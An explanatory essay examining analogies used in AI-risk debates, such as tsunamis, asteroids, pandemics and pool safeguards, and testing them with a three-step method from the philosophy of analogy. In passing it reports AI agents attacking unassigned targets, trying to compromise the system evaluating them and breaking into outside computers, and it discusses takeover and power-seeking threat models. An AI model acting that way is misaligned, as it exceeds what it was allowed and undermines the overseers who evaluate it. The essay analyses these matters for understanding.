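# Analogies for AI risk drawn from natural hazards and internet governance, and where they mislead

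## What is an argument from analogy, and how can it be tested?

Analogies for AI risk compare the dangers of artificial intelligence to dangers that people already know. Researchers, officials and journalists compare the arrival of advanced AI to a tsunami, its safeguards to the fences and swimming lessons that protect children near a pool, and its regulation to the way governments and companies came to manage the early internet. Some speakers only want to help listeners picture the risk. Others want to argue that because a measure worked against floods, for example, a similar one should work for AI. The same sentence can be used for either purpose, and listeners often cannot tell which the speaker intended.

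A *natural hazard* is a physical or biological process, such as a flood, an earthquake or an epidemic, that can harm people but involves no intent. *Internet governance* means the standards, institutions, laws and company rules used to run the internet and limit harm on it. An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and acting on other systems. For example, it might write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. *Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not want.

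### What people use analogies for

An analogy compares a familiar case, the *source*, to a less familiar one, the *target*. *Analogical Reasoning* (Gentner and Smith, 2012) gives the example "An electric circuit is like a plumbing system", where plumbing is the source and the circuit is the target. A *disanalogy* is a difference between the two. Every analogy has many disanalogies, and most are harmless. For example, the plumbing comparison is still useful even though wires don't carry water. A disanalogy matters when the conclusion depends on the feature that differs.

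Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) describes the basic form of an argument from analogy. Two things, the source and the target, are known to be alike in certain respects. The source has some further feature, so the target is concluded to have it too, or something like it. The conclusion never follows with certainty, and the strength of the support varies widely. Thomas Reid made a very weak argument of this kind in 1785, when he argued that other planets might carry life because they orbit the sun as the Earth does, turn on an axis, and in several cases have moons. A much stronger analogy is used in engineering, where the equations for ideal fluid flow match those for twisting stress in a solid. An engineer can therefore measure water flowing through a model made of pipes and work out the stress in a structure before it is built.

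An analogy can be used in three ways. It can *illustrate*, as when a teacher compares a battery to a reservoir, and it succeeds if the student understands batteries better. It can *suggest a hypothesis*. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, noted that pointed metal attracts the fluid, and wondered whether it would also attract lightning. He did not treat the list as settling the question, and ended the passage with "Let the experiment be made." An analogy can also *support a conclusion*, as the water model does for the engineer.

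An analogy needs proof that the likeness is relevant only when it is used to support a conclusion. A student can check the battery lesson against a textbook, and Franklin tested his guess with an experiment, but someone who accepts a conclusion *because of* an analogy has no other support for it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) makes a similar distinction for comparisons between AI and nuclear technology. One of the looser uses it describes is making ambitious policy proposals respectable enough to discuss, which requires some similarity between the two fields but much less than copying a nuclear policy would. A failed comparison can also be useful, because it helps to know why a policy that worked for nuclear technology would not work for AI.

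The loose uses of analogy have a good record. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) recounts how early twentieth-century psychology, with its talk of rewards and learning, influenced the algorithms that AI researchers call reinforcement learning, and how those algorithms then gave neuroscientists an explanation of what dopamine neurons do. The shared vocabulary helped both fields without requiring researchers to treat brains and programs as the same thing. But a guiding analogy can also narrow the range of explanations that researchers look for. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought of atoms as tuning forks and searched the light that atoms emit for the patterns of a vibrating fork. Quantum theory later explained that light in an entirely different way.

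### What makes a likeness relevant

Counting similarities and differences does not show how strong an analogy is, because even a perfect formal similarity can be irrelevant to the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows a counterexample from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, behaves logically just like "is the same length as", said of line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude that line segments of the same length do too.

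Much of the vocabulary for discussing analogies comes from Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science writing in the 1960s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* explains her terms using the model of a gas as a collection of billiard balls. The *positive analogy* is what the balls and the gas molecules share, such as having mass. The *negative analogy* is what they do not share, such as colour. The *neutral analogy* is what is not yet known to be shared or not, and it is the source of new hypotheses. Research can then show that neutral properties are positive or negative. Niels Bohr's model of the atom fitted hydrogen well, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the neutral analogies turned out to be negative when physicists applied the model to atoms with more than one electron.

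Hesse also saw that an analogy needs more than a list of matching features. Within the source, those features must be connected to the one that the arguer wants to transfer. Hesse required this connection to be causal, which is a little too strict. Franklin knew that the twelve properties and the attraction to points went together, but he knew of no causal link between them.

The psychologist Dedre Gentner studied how people understand analogies. According to *Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983), a good analogy carries over relations between objects and mostly leaves out the attributes of single objects. Batteries and reservoirs both store energy and release it to drive something else, and their shape, size and colour don't matter. Some relations also matter more than others. When people hear that an atom is like the solar system, they carry over the fact that the sun is more massive than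 the planets, but not the fact that it is hotter. Mass belongs to a connected system of relations. The attraction between sun and planet has the form GMm/R², where M and m are the two masses, R is the distance and G is a constant, and that force together with the masses determines which body circles which. The attraction in the atom has the same form, with electric charges in place of the masses. Temperature plays no part in either system. Gentner calls this preference for connected systems *systematicity*.

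This holds up well as an account of what people find convincing, but it is flawed as a standard for what *ought* to convince them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the flaw with the argument that simple organisms might live on Mars because microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Present-day Mars is freezing, so it matches Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. By systematicity, the argument should therefore be stronger for Mars today. It is actually weaker, because the added similarity is the cold, which makes life less likely.

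Bartha's own proposal is to examine the source first and then compare it with the target. The source must have a clear link between the known similarities and the feature to be transferred, and there must be reason to think that a link of the same kind could hold in the target. The link can be causal, statistical, functional or logical. For example, of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area, which might suggest that of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. We can test this analogy by writing out the proof for rectangles, identifying the assumptions it uses, and checking whether each has a counterpart in three dimensions. A difference between rectangles and boxes that breaks the proof is a *critical disanalogy*, and the other differences can be ignored.

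Another philosopher, John Norton, thinks the search for such criteria is hopeless, because each analogical inference rests on particular facts about the two cases and no scheme will ever be detailed enough to replace knowing them. Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, agrees that no universal rule exists but replies that the two conditions were never meant as one. They structure a discussion between an enthusiastic advocate of an analogy and a polite, moderately sceptical critic. The dispute matters less to someone comparing AI with earthquakes, since both philosophers would say that person needs to find out how earthquakes and AI systems work.

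### A three-step test

Bartha's conditions turn into a procedure that needs no philosophy to apply:

1. State the lesson to be transferred, as a claim that could be false.
2. Name the mechanism that makes the lesson true in the source.
3. Check whether the target has that mechanism.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example from English law. In 1932 the House of Lords held that a ginger beer manufacturer owed a duty of reasonable care to a consumer who fell ill from a bottle with a dead snail in it. Later litigants wanted to apply the same lesson to other products, which was that whoever makes or repairs a thing must answer to the people it injures. This lesson was right for ginger beer because the harm was foreseeable, the consumer could not examine the contents before drinking them, and only the manufacturer could have caught the fault.

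Two other cases serve as targets for the ginger beer analogy. In the first, an engineering firm repaired a lift badly and it collapsed. A lift looks nothing like a bottle, but the court extended the duty to the firm. In the second, a defective crane injured a workman. A crane is at least as much like a lift as a lift is like a bottle, but the principle did not apply, because the workman had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects. In the ginger beer case, the duty had depended on the drinker being unable to examine the contents. Counting similarities would therefore have given the wrong answer in at least one of the two cases.

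Checking the target for the mechanism does not always give a clear answer. Often nobody knows yet whether the mechanism is there, so the analogy is still a hypothesis, in Hesse's neutral column, and should not be used to support a conclusion. The mechanism may also be present alongside something that counteracts it, as with the cold on Mars. If the mechanism is absent, the argument fails, but its conclusion may still be true for some other reason, which its advocates would then have to give.

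Franklin was right about the lightning rod even though he could name no mechanism, so an argument from analogy can succeed without one. But he could test his conclusion by experiment. Nobody wants to run that experiment for the worst outcomes that people fear from AI, so a missing mechanism weakens an argument about those outcomes more.

### How analogies act on AI policy

This matters because analogies are more than decoration. The fullest evidence for that is in the Institute for Law & AI's 2023 review *AI is Like…*, by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas. Maas collected 55 analogies for AI from expert, political and public debate and sorted them into five groups.

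| Group | What the terms describe | An example | Where it points policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essence | What AI is | Black box | Opacity, missing accountability |
| Operation | How AI works | Evolutionary process | Unpredictable or perverse solutions |
| Relation | How people stand towards AI | Animal | Liability, protection from abuse |
| Function | What people use AI for | Strategic asset, like nuclear weapons | Arms races, proliferation |
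| Impact | Side effects of AI | "Algorithmic black swan" | Preparedness for rare catastrophes |

The terms can have conflicting implications. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* contrasts "black box", which implies that nobody can find out how the system works, with "organism", which implies that researchers can study its development and behaviour as biologists do. Maas's list of 55 includes no flood, earthquake or tsunami, though Maas does not present it as complete. Maas's review discusses the internet as another technology that people understood through metaphors. "Information superhighway" suggested public funding and federal regulation. "Cyberspace" suggested a separate territory, and the US military treated it as a domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space, which helped lead to the creation of US Cyber Command. A person who compares AI to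 the internet is therefore also drawing on ideas from these earlier metaphors.

Maas argues that analogies affect a technology at five stages. They affect which inventions attract engineers and money. Calling the electric car a "computer on wheels", for example, reportedly helped to keep engineers interested after General Motors cancelled its early model. Analogies also affect which academic disciplines study a technology's effects, which problems reach the regulatory agenda, and which remedies then look natural to officials. If AI is a "product", product safety law seems to fit, and officials overlook dangers that arise while a company is still developing a system. Finally, analogies affect decisions in legislatures and courts. In lawsuits over image generators, the plaintiffs called the models "collage tools" that store compressed copies of artists' work, which suggests copyright infringement.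 Others compared the models to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting and keeps no copy, which suggests fair use.

The strength of this effect is hard to judge, because much of the evidence is historical and it is hard to say what would have happened under another name. In a 2011 experiment that Maas cites, participants who read about crime as a "beast" leaned towards law-and-order measures, while those who read about it as a "virus" put more weight on measures resembling public health. But most of the "virus" readers still preferred law and order, though by a smaller majority than the "beast" readers.

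Maas holds that a metaphor cannot strictly be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. That seems right for illustrations but too generous to arguments, as one of Maas's own cases shows. In debates over whether to publish AI research that criminals could misuse, some people appealed to computer security, where disclosing a flaw has traditionally helped the defenders. We can test this argument with the three steps. The lesson is that openness favours defence. The mechanism is patching, since somebody can fix a software flaw once it is known. The check fails for many uses of AI, because attackers may exploit weaknesses in people or institutions, and nobody can patch human credulity the way a company patches a browser. The comparison may still hold where the weakness is in software, but it fails as a general argument for publishing everything.

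### Should people stop using them?

Some participants in the debate over AI risk would discard most of its analogies. They complain that speakers offer comparisons in place of arguments, and that listeners mistake an image for a model of how AI will behave. They also think that people pick the image to suit the conclusion. A popular comparison likens training an AI system to raising a chimpanzee at home, which is charming when young but can tear off its keeper's face as an adult, however kindly it was raised. The chimpanzee example shows that misalignment is possible, but gives no reason to think it is likely. On that question, a comparison with raising a golden retriever, which would suggest a safer outcome, is just as relevant.

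The critics make the same objection to the analogy with evolution. That analogy holds that natural selection shaped humans to spread their genes, but humans now pursue many other things, so a trained AI system may also drop the aims of its training when it meets new conditions. The critics reply that modern people each learned their behaviour in the modern world, rather than learning it on the ancient savannah and carrying it into cities. Ancient and modern people therefore went through separate courses of training, while the argument requires a single trained system that moves from one setting to another. On this view, anyone arguing from precedent should gather all the relevant cases, including the inconvenient ones, and see how often the outcome occurred.

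People can choose analogies selectively without being dishonest, because memory is selective too. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, describes an experiment in which people had to argue for a course of action by analogy and could draw on popular films they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. 70 percent used the film when the situation resembled it on the surface, compared with 30 percent when only the underlying relations matched. Experts do better in their own fields. Still, the first comparison that comes to mind probably does so because of surface resemblance, which is a poor guide to whether the mechanism matches.

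Defenders of analogy reply that nobody can describe a new thing without comparing it to familiar ones. Critics who prefer plain description tend to say that AI systems will be born into human society, fill human-shaped roles and befriend millions of people, which implicitly compares them to children growing up. Technical language also contains metaphors. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that "artificial brain" and "thinking machine" are metaphors that influence what people expect. According to research that Maas reports, even formal definitions of AI sway the discussion. AI researchers more often define the field by what its techniques do, while policymakers more often define it by comparison with human performance, which may turn policymakers' attention towards future threats. The defenders add that an open analogy is easier to challenge than a hidden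 one, because everyone can see what the speaker has assumed.

The two sides are mostly talking about different uses of analogy. The critics make a strong case against using analogies to support a conclusion. Their case also applies to illustrations, since a vivid enough picture can persuade people without anyone having made an argument, but it barely applies to analogies that suggest hypotheses. The reply successfully defends using analogies to illustrate and to suggest hypotheses, and it is right that banning analogies would only lead people to use them without acknowledging it. But it doesn't justify using analogies as support, because the fact that people cannot think without comparisons is not evidence that AI systems resemble chimpanzees.

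A more modest proposal from the same debate is to pair each analogy with a rival and explain the choice between them, which fits well with the three-step test. For example, a chimpanzee raised by people is dangerous because it inherits a wild animal's dispositions, which no upbringing removes. A golden retriever is mostly safe because breeders selected its ancestors over many generations for living with humans. AI developers also select, by training and testing models and keeping the versions that behave well. Researchers can investigate whether that selection changes a system's aims, or only its behaviour while somebody is watching, by studying AI systems directly.

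## Why is AI compared to a tsunami or an asteroid?

In February 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told the podcast host Nikhil Kamath that AI models were close to human-level intelligence and that society had hardly noticed. "It's as if this tsunami is coming at us," he said, according to The Singju Post's *People by WTF w Dario Amodei the AI tsunami is here transcript* (2026). He added that the wave was close enough to see on the horizon, and that people were explaining it away as a trick of the light.

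The American columnist Peggy Noonan described the same scene more bleakly that winter in *Brace Yourself for the AI Tsunami*. In Noonan's version, the people on the beach do look at the wave. They think "It's huge" and "We can't stop it", and they don't know which way to run. Noonan ends by wondering whether there is any safe ground.

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, made a more formal comparison in a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories included Bill Gates, the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The computer scientist Meredith Ringel Morris (2026), in *VET*, suggests that some signatories may have wanted only to tell policymakers that the risk was above zero, perhaps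 over a very long time. Headlines then implied that experts thought extinction might be near.

The statement ranks AI beside two other dangers without claiming that it works like either of them. Someone can agree that AI deserves as much attention as pandemics and still doubt that quarantine or vaccines have a useful counterpart for AI. Pandemics are the only one of the two dangers that can be a natural hazard, and they can also start in a laboratory.

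Asteroids, too, mostly come up as one item in a list. *AI could possibly end humanity*, by the New York Times journalists Broad and Metz (September 2026), sets AI beside killer asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and eruptions from the sun. It also mentions the more hopeful idea that humanity might put its quarrels aside if it saw an asteroid on a collision course. An asteroid could unite people because everyone could check the same orbit and nobody would gain from the impact. But experts disagree about whether the danger from AI is real, and companies and governments expect to gain a great deal from the technology. A closer analogy would be an asteroid that several companies were towing towards Earth to mine.

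Members of the public rarely make these comparisons themselves. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked roughly 12,000 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and sorted the answers into 20 common types. The most common were tools and brains, at about 10 percent each, and search engines, at 9 percent. None of the 20 was a natural disaster. A few people compared AI to the ocean, but they meant there was a lot to discover. Public opinion may have changed since then, but executives and columnists seem to have introduced the tsunami image to the public.

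### What the tsunami image claims

Calling AI a tsunami implies at least three claims: that it is coming, that it is large, and that it can kill people without malice. Any of these could be true without the rest, and the comparison supports some of them better than others.

Once an earthquake displaces the seabed and the water above it, a tsunami is certain to arrive, and no human decision can stop the wave. AI has no such mechanism. More capable systems arrive because companies raise money, build data centres, start training runs and release the results, and people decide whether to take each of those steps. If the next generation of AI is bound to come, the reason must be something other than physical momentum.

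Competition is the best candidate explanation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the AI companies' position to a game theory puzzle in which every player would be better off if all held back, but each has a reason not to hold back alone. Several OpenAI employees who signed a petition for a slower pace that summer made similar comparisons. Leo Gao compared the coming "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, and concluded that companies must coordinate to slow the race. Alex Zhao compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

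These images are as frightening as the tsunami, but they involve people. Competition could make AI's arrival very likely, but an agreement among the competitors could change that likelihood, whereas a coastal town has nobody to negotiate with about a tsunami.

Comparing AI to a tsunami shows how large the speaker expects AI's effects to be, but it provides little evidence that they will be that large. Instruments in the ocean can measure a tsunami before it reaches land, whereas estimates of AI's effects are forecasts, and forecasters disagree widely. A claim that the effects will be huge has to be supported with evidence about AI.

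People who use the tsunami comparison most seriously often do so because a tsunami kills without malice.

### Is capability dangerous without a motive?

Some people who are worried about AI compare it to a natural disaster to argue that it is dangerous because of what it can do, and that the question of what it wants can wait. Newcomers who hear that AI might kill everyone often ask why it would want to. They picture science-fiction robots, see no reason why a machine would hate them, and stop worrying. A full answer has to explain that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, and that most goals would give it reasons to gather power and avoid being switched off. People use the comparison to make the case for worrying about AI without explaining those two ideas first.

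The argument begins with an imaginary library, from a story by Jorge Luis Borges, that contains every possible book. One of those books must be a correct and detailed plan for killing everyone on Earth. Nobody wrote it and it has no wishes, but anyone who found a copy should still burn it unread, because even if most people are decent, it would take only one reader to carry out the plan.

In this argument, intelligence is skill at searching the library. A good searcher learns from each wrong book where to look next, instead of pulling books off the shelves at random. Humans have already found the book on how to kill moths, which no moth could understand. A system much more intelligent than humans could presumably find the book on how to kill humans. The advocates conclude that people should treat such a system as cautiously as they would the book.

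They concede that nobody has a good reason to keep a manual for extinction, whereas there are good reasons to eventually want a system that could also find the book on how to cure cancer. But they insist that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to build the system. Even a one percent chance of disaster would be far too high, they say, since one percent of humanity is more people than died in the Second World War.

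The advocates admit to some of their assumptions: that a working plan exists even after people have put safeguards in place, that the system could find it almost at once, and that nobody could interrupt the search. They also accept that each safeguard makes the plan more complicated and so raises the intelligence needed to find it. This concession is important because it means safeguards have some value even against a very capable system.

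Recognising the right book is also a problem, because the library holds countless plans that look equally good but fail partway through. In the thought experiment, a genie certifies that the book is accurate, and the advocates grant that nobody could be sure without the genie. A real system would probably have to test parts of its plan in the world, at least where the plan involved viruses or panicking governments, and testing would take time and might alert somebody.

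The comparison with natural disasters is misleading because a tsunami does damage without anyone acting, while an AI's plan does nothing until someone or something carries it out. Advocates of the comparison reply that very little agency is needed once the knowledge is available. That may be true, but a tsunami needs none, so the danger from AI still depends on who or what acts on the plan.

A person could use AI to cause a catastrophe. Broad and Metz report that scientists have long known that a gallon of anthrax, if suitably distributed, could end human life. Several states have been suspected of holding anthrax, but none has tried this. States have a reason for restraint, because an attacker would face retaliation. Distributing the anthrax that way would also be very difficult, but the case at least shows that dangerous knowledge can exist for decades without a catastrophe. It is less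 reassuring about small groups that don't fear retaliation, and AI might help those groups most.

Or the AI system itself could act. This raises again the question that the argument set out to avoid, which is what the system is pursuing. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports Amodei's account that the agents attacked targets nobody had told them to attack and tried to compromise the system that was evaluating them. Agents could do everything he describes without malice, so the argument still doesn't have to assume that an AI system would be malicious.

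The argument is right on its narrowest point, that a capable system can do great harm without hatred, and this is a good reason to demand evidence of safety before building one. But that demand fits poorly with the tsunami comparison used to support it, because a burden of proof can only fall on someone with a choice, such as a drug company that wants to sell a new medicine.

### Nobody builds a tsunami

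The main objection to these images is that people who picture AI as a wave may forget that companies are making it and could make it differently, more slowly, or not at all. Angelo (2026), who reported the tsunami remark for Fortune in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, pointed out that Anthropic had helped to create the wave and had launched several new business products that same day. Noonan is happy to use the image, but notes that such warnings are convenient for AI executives, who can say later that everyone had been told.

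Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) makes the objection about responsibility in general terms. It urges journalists, academics, policymakers and teachers to stop repeating company narratives that AI is inevitable, and to look at the choices that companies, governments and civil society make. It objects that studies of AI and jobs often treat the technology as something that happens to workers, when employers deploy it for their own reasons. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (Rehak, 2025) adds that describing AI systems as independent agents diverts attention from the organisations that build, buy and use them. It also denies that current systems have any real agency, which is a separate and more doubtful claim. An organisation can be fully responsible for a system that does things nobody asked for, just as a dog's owner is responsible for its bites.

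Talk of inevitability is common. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Amodei's January 2026 essay described the arrival of powerful AI as a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable". In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev cite earlier research that found the same theme in policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. They also compare three camps: people who fear extinction, people who want AI to develop as fast as possible, and critics who concentrate on present harms. They conclude that all three treat the future of AI as settled and so narrow the range of policies that seem worth discussing.

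The evidence for that last conclusion is thin. Oldenburg and Papyshev read one text from each camp. By their own description, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose text warns of extinction, calls for an "off switch" and an international effort to halt or strictly regulate AI development. People who thought the outcome was settled would not ask for an off switch. It seems possible to talk about AI in apocalyptic terms and still insist that humans can stop it, but comparing AI to a natural disaster makes it harder to express both ideas together.

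A defender of Amodei would say his remark was about the failure to prepare for AI, not about whether anyone could stop it. He made it while explaining what had disappointed him over the previous two years. Technical work on controlling AI had gone a little better than he expected, but public awareness had gone a little worse, so governments had not acted. On this reading, the image works well because it focuses on the people who dismiss the wave as a trick of the light.

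Amodei's later actions fit this reading. On 12 September 2026 he published an essay arguing that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*, Axios). He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. Under his three-step plan, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, AI companies in democratic countries would coordinate, and then the rest of the world would join them, perhaps with a limit on how fast AI systems may improve their successors. He did not propose an end to training. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with the call.

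A tsunami can't be slowed down, and Amodei evidently doesn't think the same is true of AI. But in the February interview he also said he wanted sensible regulation that didn't slow the technology down. At that time he treated its speed as more or less given and asked people to get ready. He changed his view of what to do between February and September, and the tsunami comparison fits the earlier view better.

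According to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026), Amodei thinks that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on preventing misalignment.

Whether it is fair to say that AI "is coming" may depend on who is listening. A school, a hospital or a small country cannot affect what the leading companies build, so for them the tsunami is a reasonable analogy. If a single company stopped, its rivals might carry on. But the analogy is wrong for the leading companies together, or for the governments that regulate them, because they can change the pace. They are also the audience Amodei was trying to persuade in his September essay.

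### Ranking AI among other dangers

Listing AI with asteroids and pandemics raises the question of how it ranks among them. James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz that people tolerate the risks they are used to and fear new ones. They worry more about flying than driving, although driving is more dangerous. Hammitt thinks AI naturally causes great concern because it is poorly understood and seems to be outside people's control.

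This explains the concern but doesn't settle whether it is justified. Decades of accident figures from airlines and road authorities show that the fear of flying is exaggerated, but no such figures exist for advanced AI. NASA can estimate the chance that an asteroid will threaten human existence this century, which it puts at essentially zero, but nobody can make a comparable estimate for AI. Hammitt sees people fearing AI because it is new, while Amodei sees them ignoring it although it is close, and both may be right about different people.

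Oren Etzioni, a professor at the University of Washington and the founding head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, gave Broad and Metz a firmer answer. Asked whether he worried more about an AI system or a virus escaping a laboratory and killing millions, he had no doubt: "The worry is the virus." An escaped virus can kill people without a plan or equipment, while an escaped AI system would still have to find a way to hurt them.

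The comparison is weak because it treats the two dangers as alternatives, when one way AI might kill millions is by helping somebody make a virus. Broad and Metz mention in the same article that Anthropic had just stopped several attempts to use its models for research that could lead to biological weapons. Etzioni also said that escaped AI systems that kill were "very far away". AI agents have since broken into outside companies' computers, which makes his claim less convincing, although breaking into computers is still a long way from killing millions of people.

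Broad and Metz are not very consistent about the rest of the list. They report that scientists consider the risk of a pandemic that wipes out most of humanity to be low, if not zero, but then cite the Oxford researcher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in 30 chance of an existential catastrophe from a pandemic over a century, which is not a low risk.

They also report that Zack Korman, founder of the AI security company Embroidery, is suspicious of where the fear of AI came from. He was at Oxford when many of these ideas took shape there, and he thinks believers now interpret every event to fit a story that is more than ten years old. That is a good reason to check how believers interpret new evidence. It is a weaker reason to doubt the fear itself, since people who made a prediction before the evidence arrived at least risked being wrong.

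### Does this language change minds?

The experiments suggest that alarming language is less powerful than critics and advocates both tend to assume. Morris, for example, worries that stories of doom lead the public to overestimate very unlikely events, to reject safe and useful applications of AI, and in extreme cases to turn violent. As an example of such violence, Morris cites the person who attacked Sam Altman's home in early 2026 and tried to set fire to OpenAI's headquarters.

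In the most relevant study, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as by saying it "thinks", changes what readers believe about it. They recruited Americans online between January and May 2026 and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. Four groups read neutral articles about either language models or recommendation systems, written with or without human terms. The wording made no substantial difference to their views.

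A fifth group of 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they rated AI's effect on society less favourably and had less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors, which express how much more probable the results are if the reading had an effect than if it had none. The factor was about 147,000 for the ratings of AI's effect on society and 37 for confidence in safety testing. The results were inconclusive for views on whether humans might lose control of AI, which is surprising because one would most expect such a packet to change those views.

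The experiment is also relevant to the objection about responsibility. If frightening descriptions of AI made people forget its developers, readers of the Doomsday packet should have blamed developers less for harm. They did not, and the evidence favoured no change by a factor of about three. The test is weak because some questions concerned small matters, such as a chatbot giving the wrong opening hours for a restaurant, and because the packet compared AI to nuclear weapons, which people build.

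FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports a three-wave survey of 7,867 US adults. The institute, an American non-profit that studies public communication, randomly assigned them to read either a short message about AI or nothing, then asked how far they agreed with various statements. Most of the messages concerned bias, meaning the way AI systems reproduce the prejudices in their data. One set explained that people choose the data, design the system and interpret the results. Two versions of this explanation reduced agreement with the idea that AI doesn't need humans, by 4.4 and 6.2 percent compared with the group that read nothing.

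The institute also tested metaphors. Messages that described AI as an "echo" of society's biases increased agreement that biased generative AI causes harm, but only by 1.75 percent. When the message added that AI echoes the interests of powerful people, the increase was 6.5 percent. The added claim seems to have mattered more than the metaphor, which is consistent with what Hou and colleagues found about wording and content.

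The FrameWorks Institute found a larger shift in focus groups and interviews, where some participants began by describing AI as an external force taking over society, much as the tsunami comparison does. After they read that AI finds patterns in data and has no human awareness, they talked about it as a technology that people can control, and they were less afraid of it. The institute counts this as progress and recommends moving away from what its summary calls "inevitable harms". But it is progress only if the fear was mistaken, which the experiment cannot show. People can become less afraid and also less well informed. The surveys date from July 2022 to March 2023, when few people had encountered an AI agent, and the claim that "AI doesn't work without people" was safer then than it is now.

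Stories can also get politicians' attention. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank to send each of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States one of six messages, chosen at random. Some messages told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, or the growing competition with China. Others offered expert information, and a control message only introduced the think tank. Legislators who received a story were 30 percent more likely than the control group to click on the material or sign up for a webinar, and expert information worked about equally well. The experiment measured only attention, so it doesn't show what the legislators came to believe or how they voted.

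None of these studies tested the effect of comparing AI to a natural disaster. The closest evidence is the experiment that described crime as a "beast" or a "virus", which found a modest effect. Researchers could easily test this directly by giving two groups the same facts about AI, but calling it a tsunami in one version and a runaway chain reaction in the other. They would then ask both groups who could stop it and who would be to blame if nobody did.

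## Is protecting people from AI like protecting children around a swimming pool?

People who compare a technology to a swimming pool usually want to talk about safeguards. A pool is a danger that families choose to live with and can make safer in several ways, whereas people can do little about a tsunami except get out of its way.

The comparison is older than today's AI. In 1998 the US Congress ordered a study of internet pornography from the National Research Council, which advises the government on science. A committee heard from experts, visited communities around the country, and reported its findings in *Youth, Pornography, and the Internet* (Thornburgh and Lin, 2002). In a passage quoted in CBS News' *Protecting Kids From Internet Porn*, the committee wrote that locks, fences and alarms all help make pools safer, but "by far the most important thing" parents can do is teach their children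 to swim.

Dick Thornburgh, a former US attorney general, chaired the committee, and Herbert Lin directed the study. *Youth, Pornography, and the Internet*, a follow-up article in Issues in Science and Technology, calls the analogy "apt, if imperfect" and names law, technology and education as the three elements of protection. Combining them is a form of *layered protection*, or defence in depth, in which harm occurs only if every safeguard fails.

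Each element had gaps. Prosecutors could pursue commercial websites, but anybody with a few hundred dollars could publish explicit pictures, and many sites were outside the United States. Filters blocked much of the explicit material but also a good deal of harmless material, and teenagers could get around them by using a friend's computer. Children take what they learn with them wherever they go. Education might also reduce the number of teenagers who wanted to look at explicit material. The article treats this as the real challenge because determined teenagers would always find a way to see it.

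One teenager told the committee that she had set up her mother's AOL account with the parental controls meant for a young teen, because she thought her mother would "freak out" at the messages she was receiving. The mother, who didn't know about the controls, was surprised to find the internet much less intrusive than people had led her to expect.

"Reliance on any one component can create a false sense of security," Thornburgh said when the report came out, according to The Washington Times. He was arguing mainly against relying on filters, but parents can also rely too heavily on education.

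### Is teaching children to swim the best protection?

At least for small children and home pools, the research on drowning doesn't support the idea that knowing how to swim matters most for safety. The committee treated that idea as common knowledge.

Cochrane's *Fencing which completely encloses all sides of a swimming pool* reviews three case-control studies, which compare drownings with similar cases in which no one drowned. The odds of a child drowning or nearly drowning were 0.27 times as high in a fenced pool as in an unfenced one. Since drowning is rare, this means fences cut the risk by about 73 percent. Fences that enclosed only the pool did much better than those that used the house as the fourth side, where a toddler can reach the water through the back door.

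NICHD's *Swimming Lessons Do Not Increase Drowning Risk in Young Children* describes a 2009 study that Ruth Brenner led at the US National Institutes of Health. Of 61 children aged one to four who drowned, 2 had taken lessons, compared with 35 of 134 similar children who had not drowned. After statistical adjustment, lessons were associated with an 88 percent reduction in drowning risk. This is better than the figure for fences, but the estimate depends on very few children and the range of plausible values is very wide.

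| Safeguard | Estimated effect on the odds of drowning | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pool fence, compared with none (includes near-drowning) | 73 percent lower | 53 to 84 percent lower |
| Fence around the pool alone, compared with three-sided fence | 83 percent lower | 56 to 93 percent lower |
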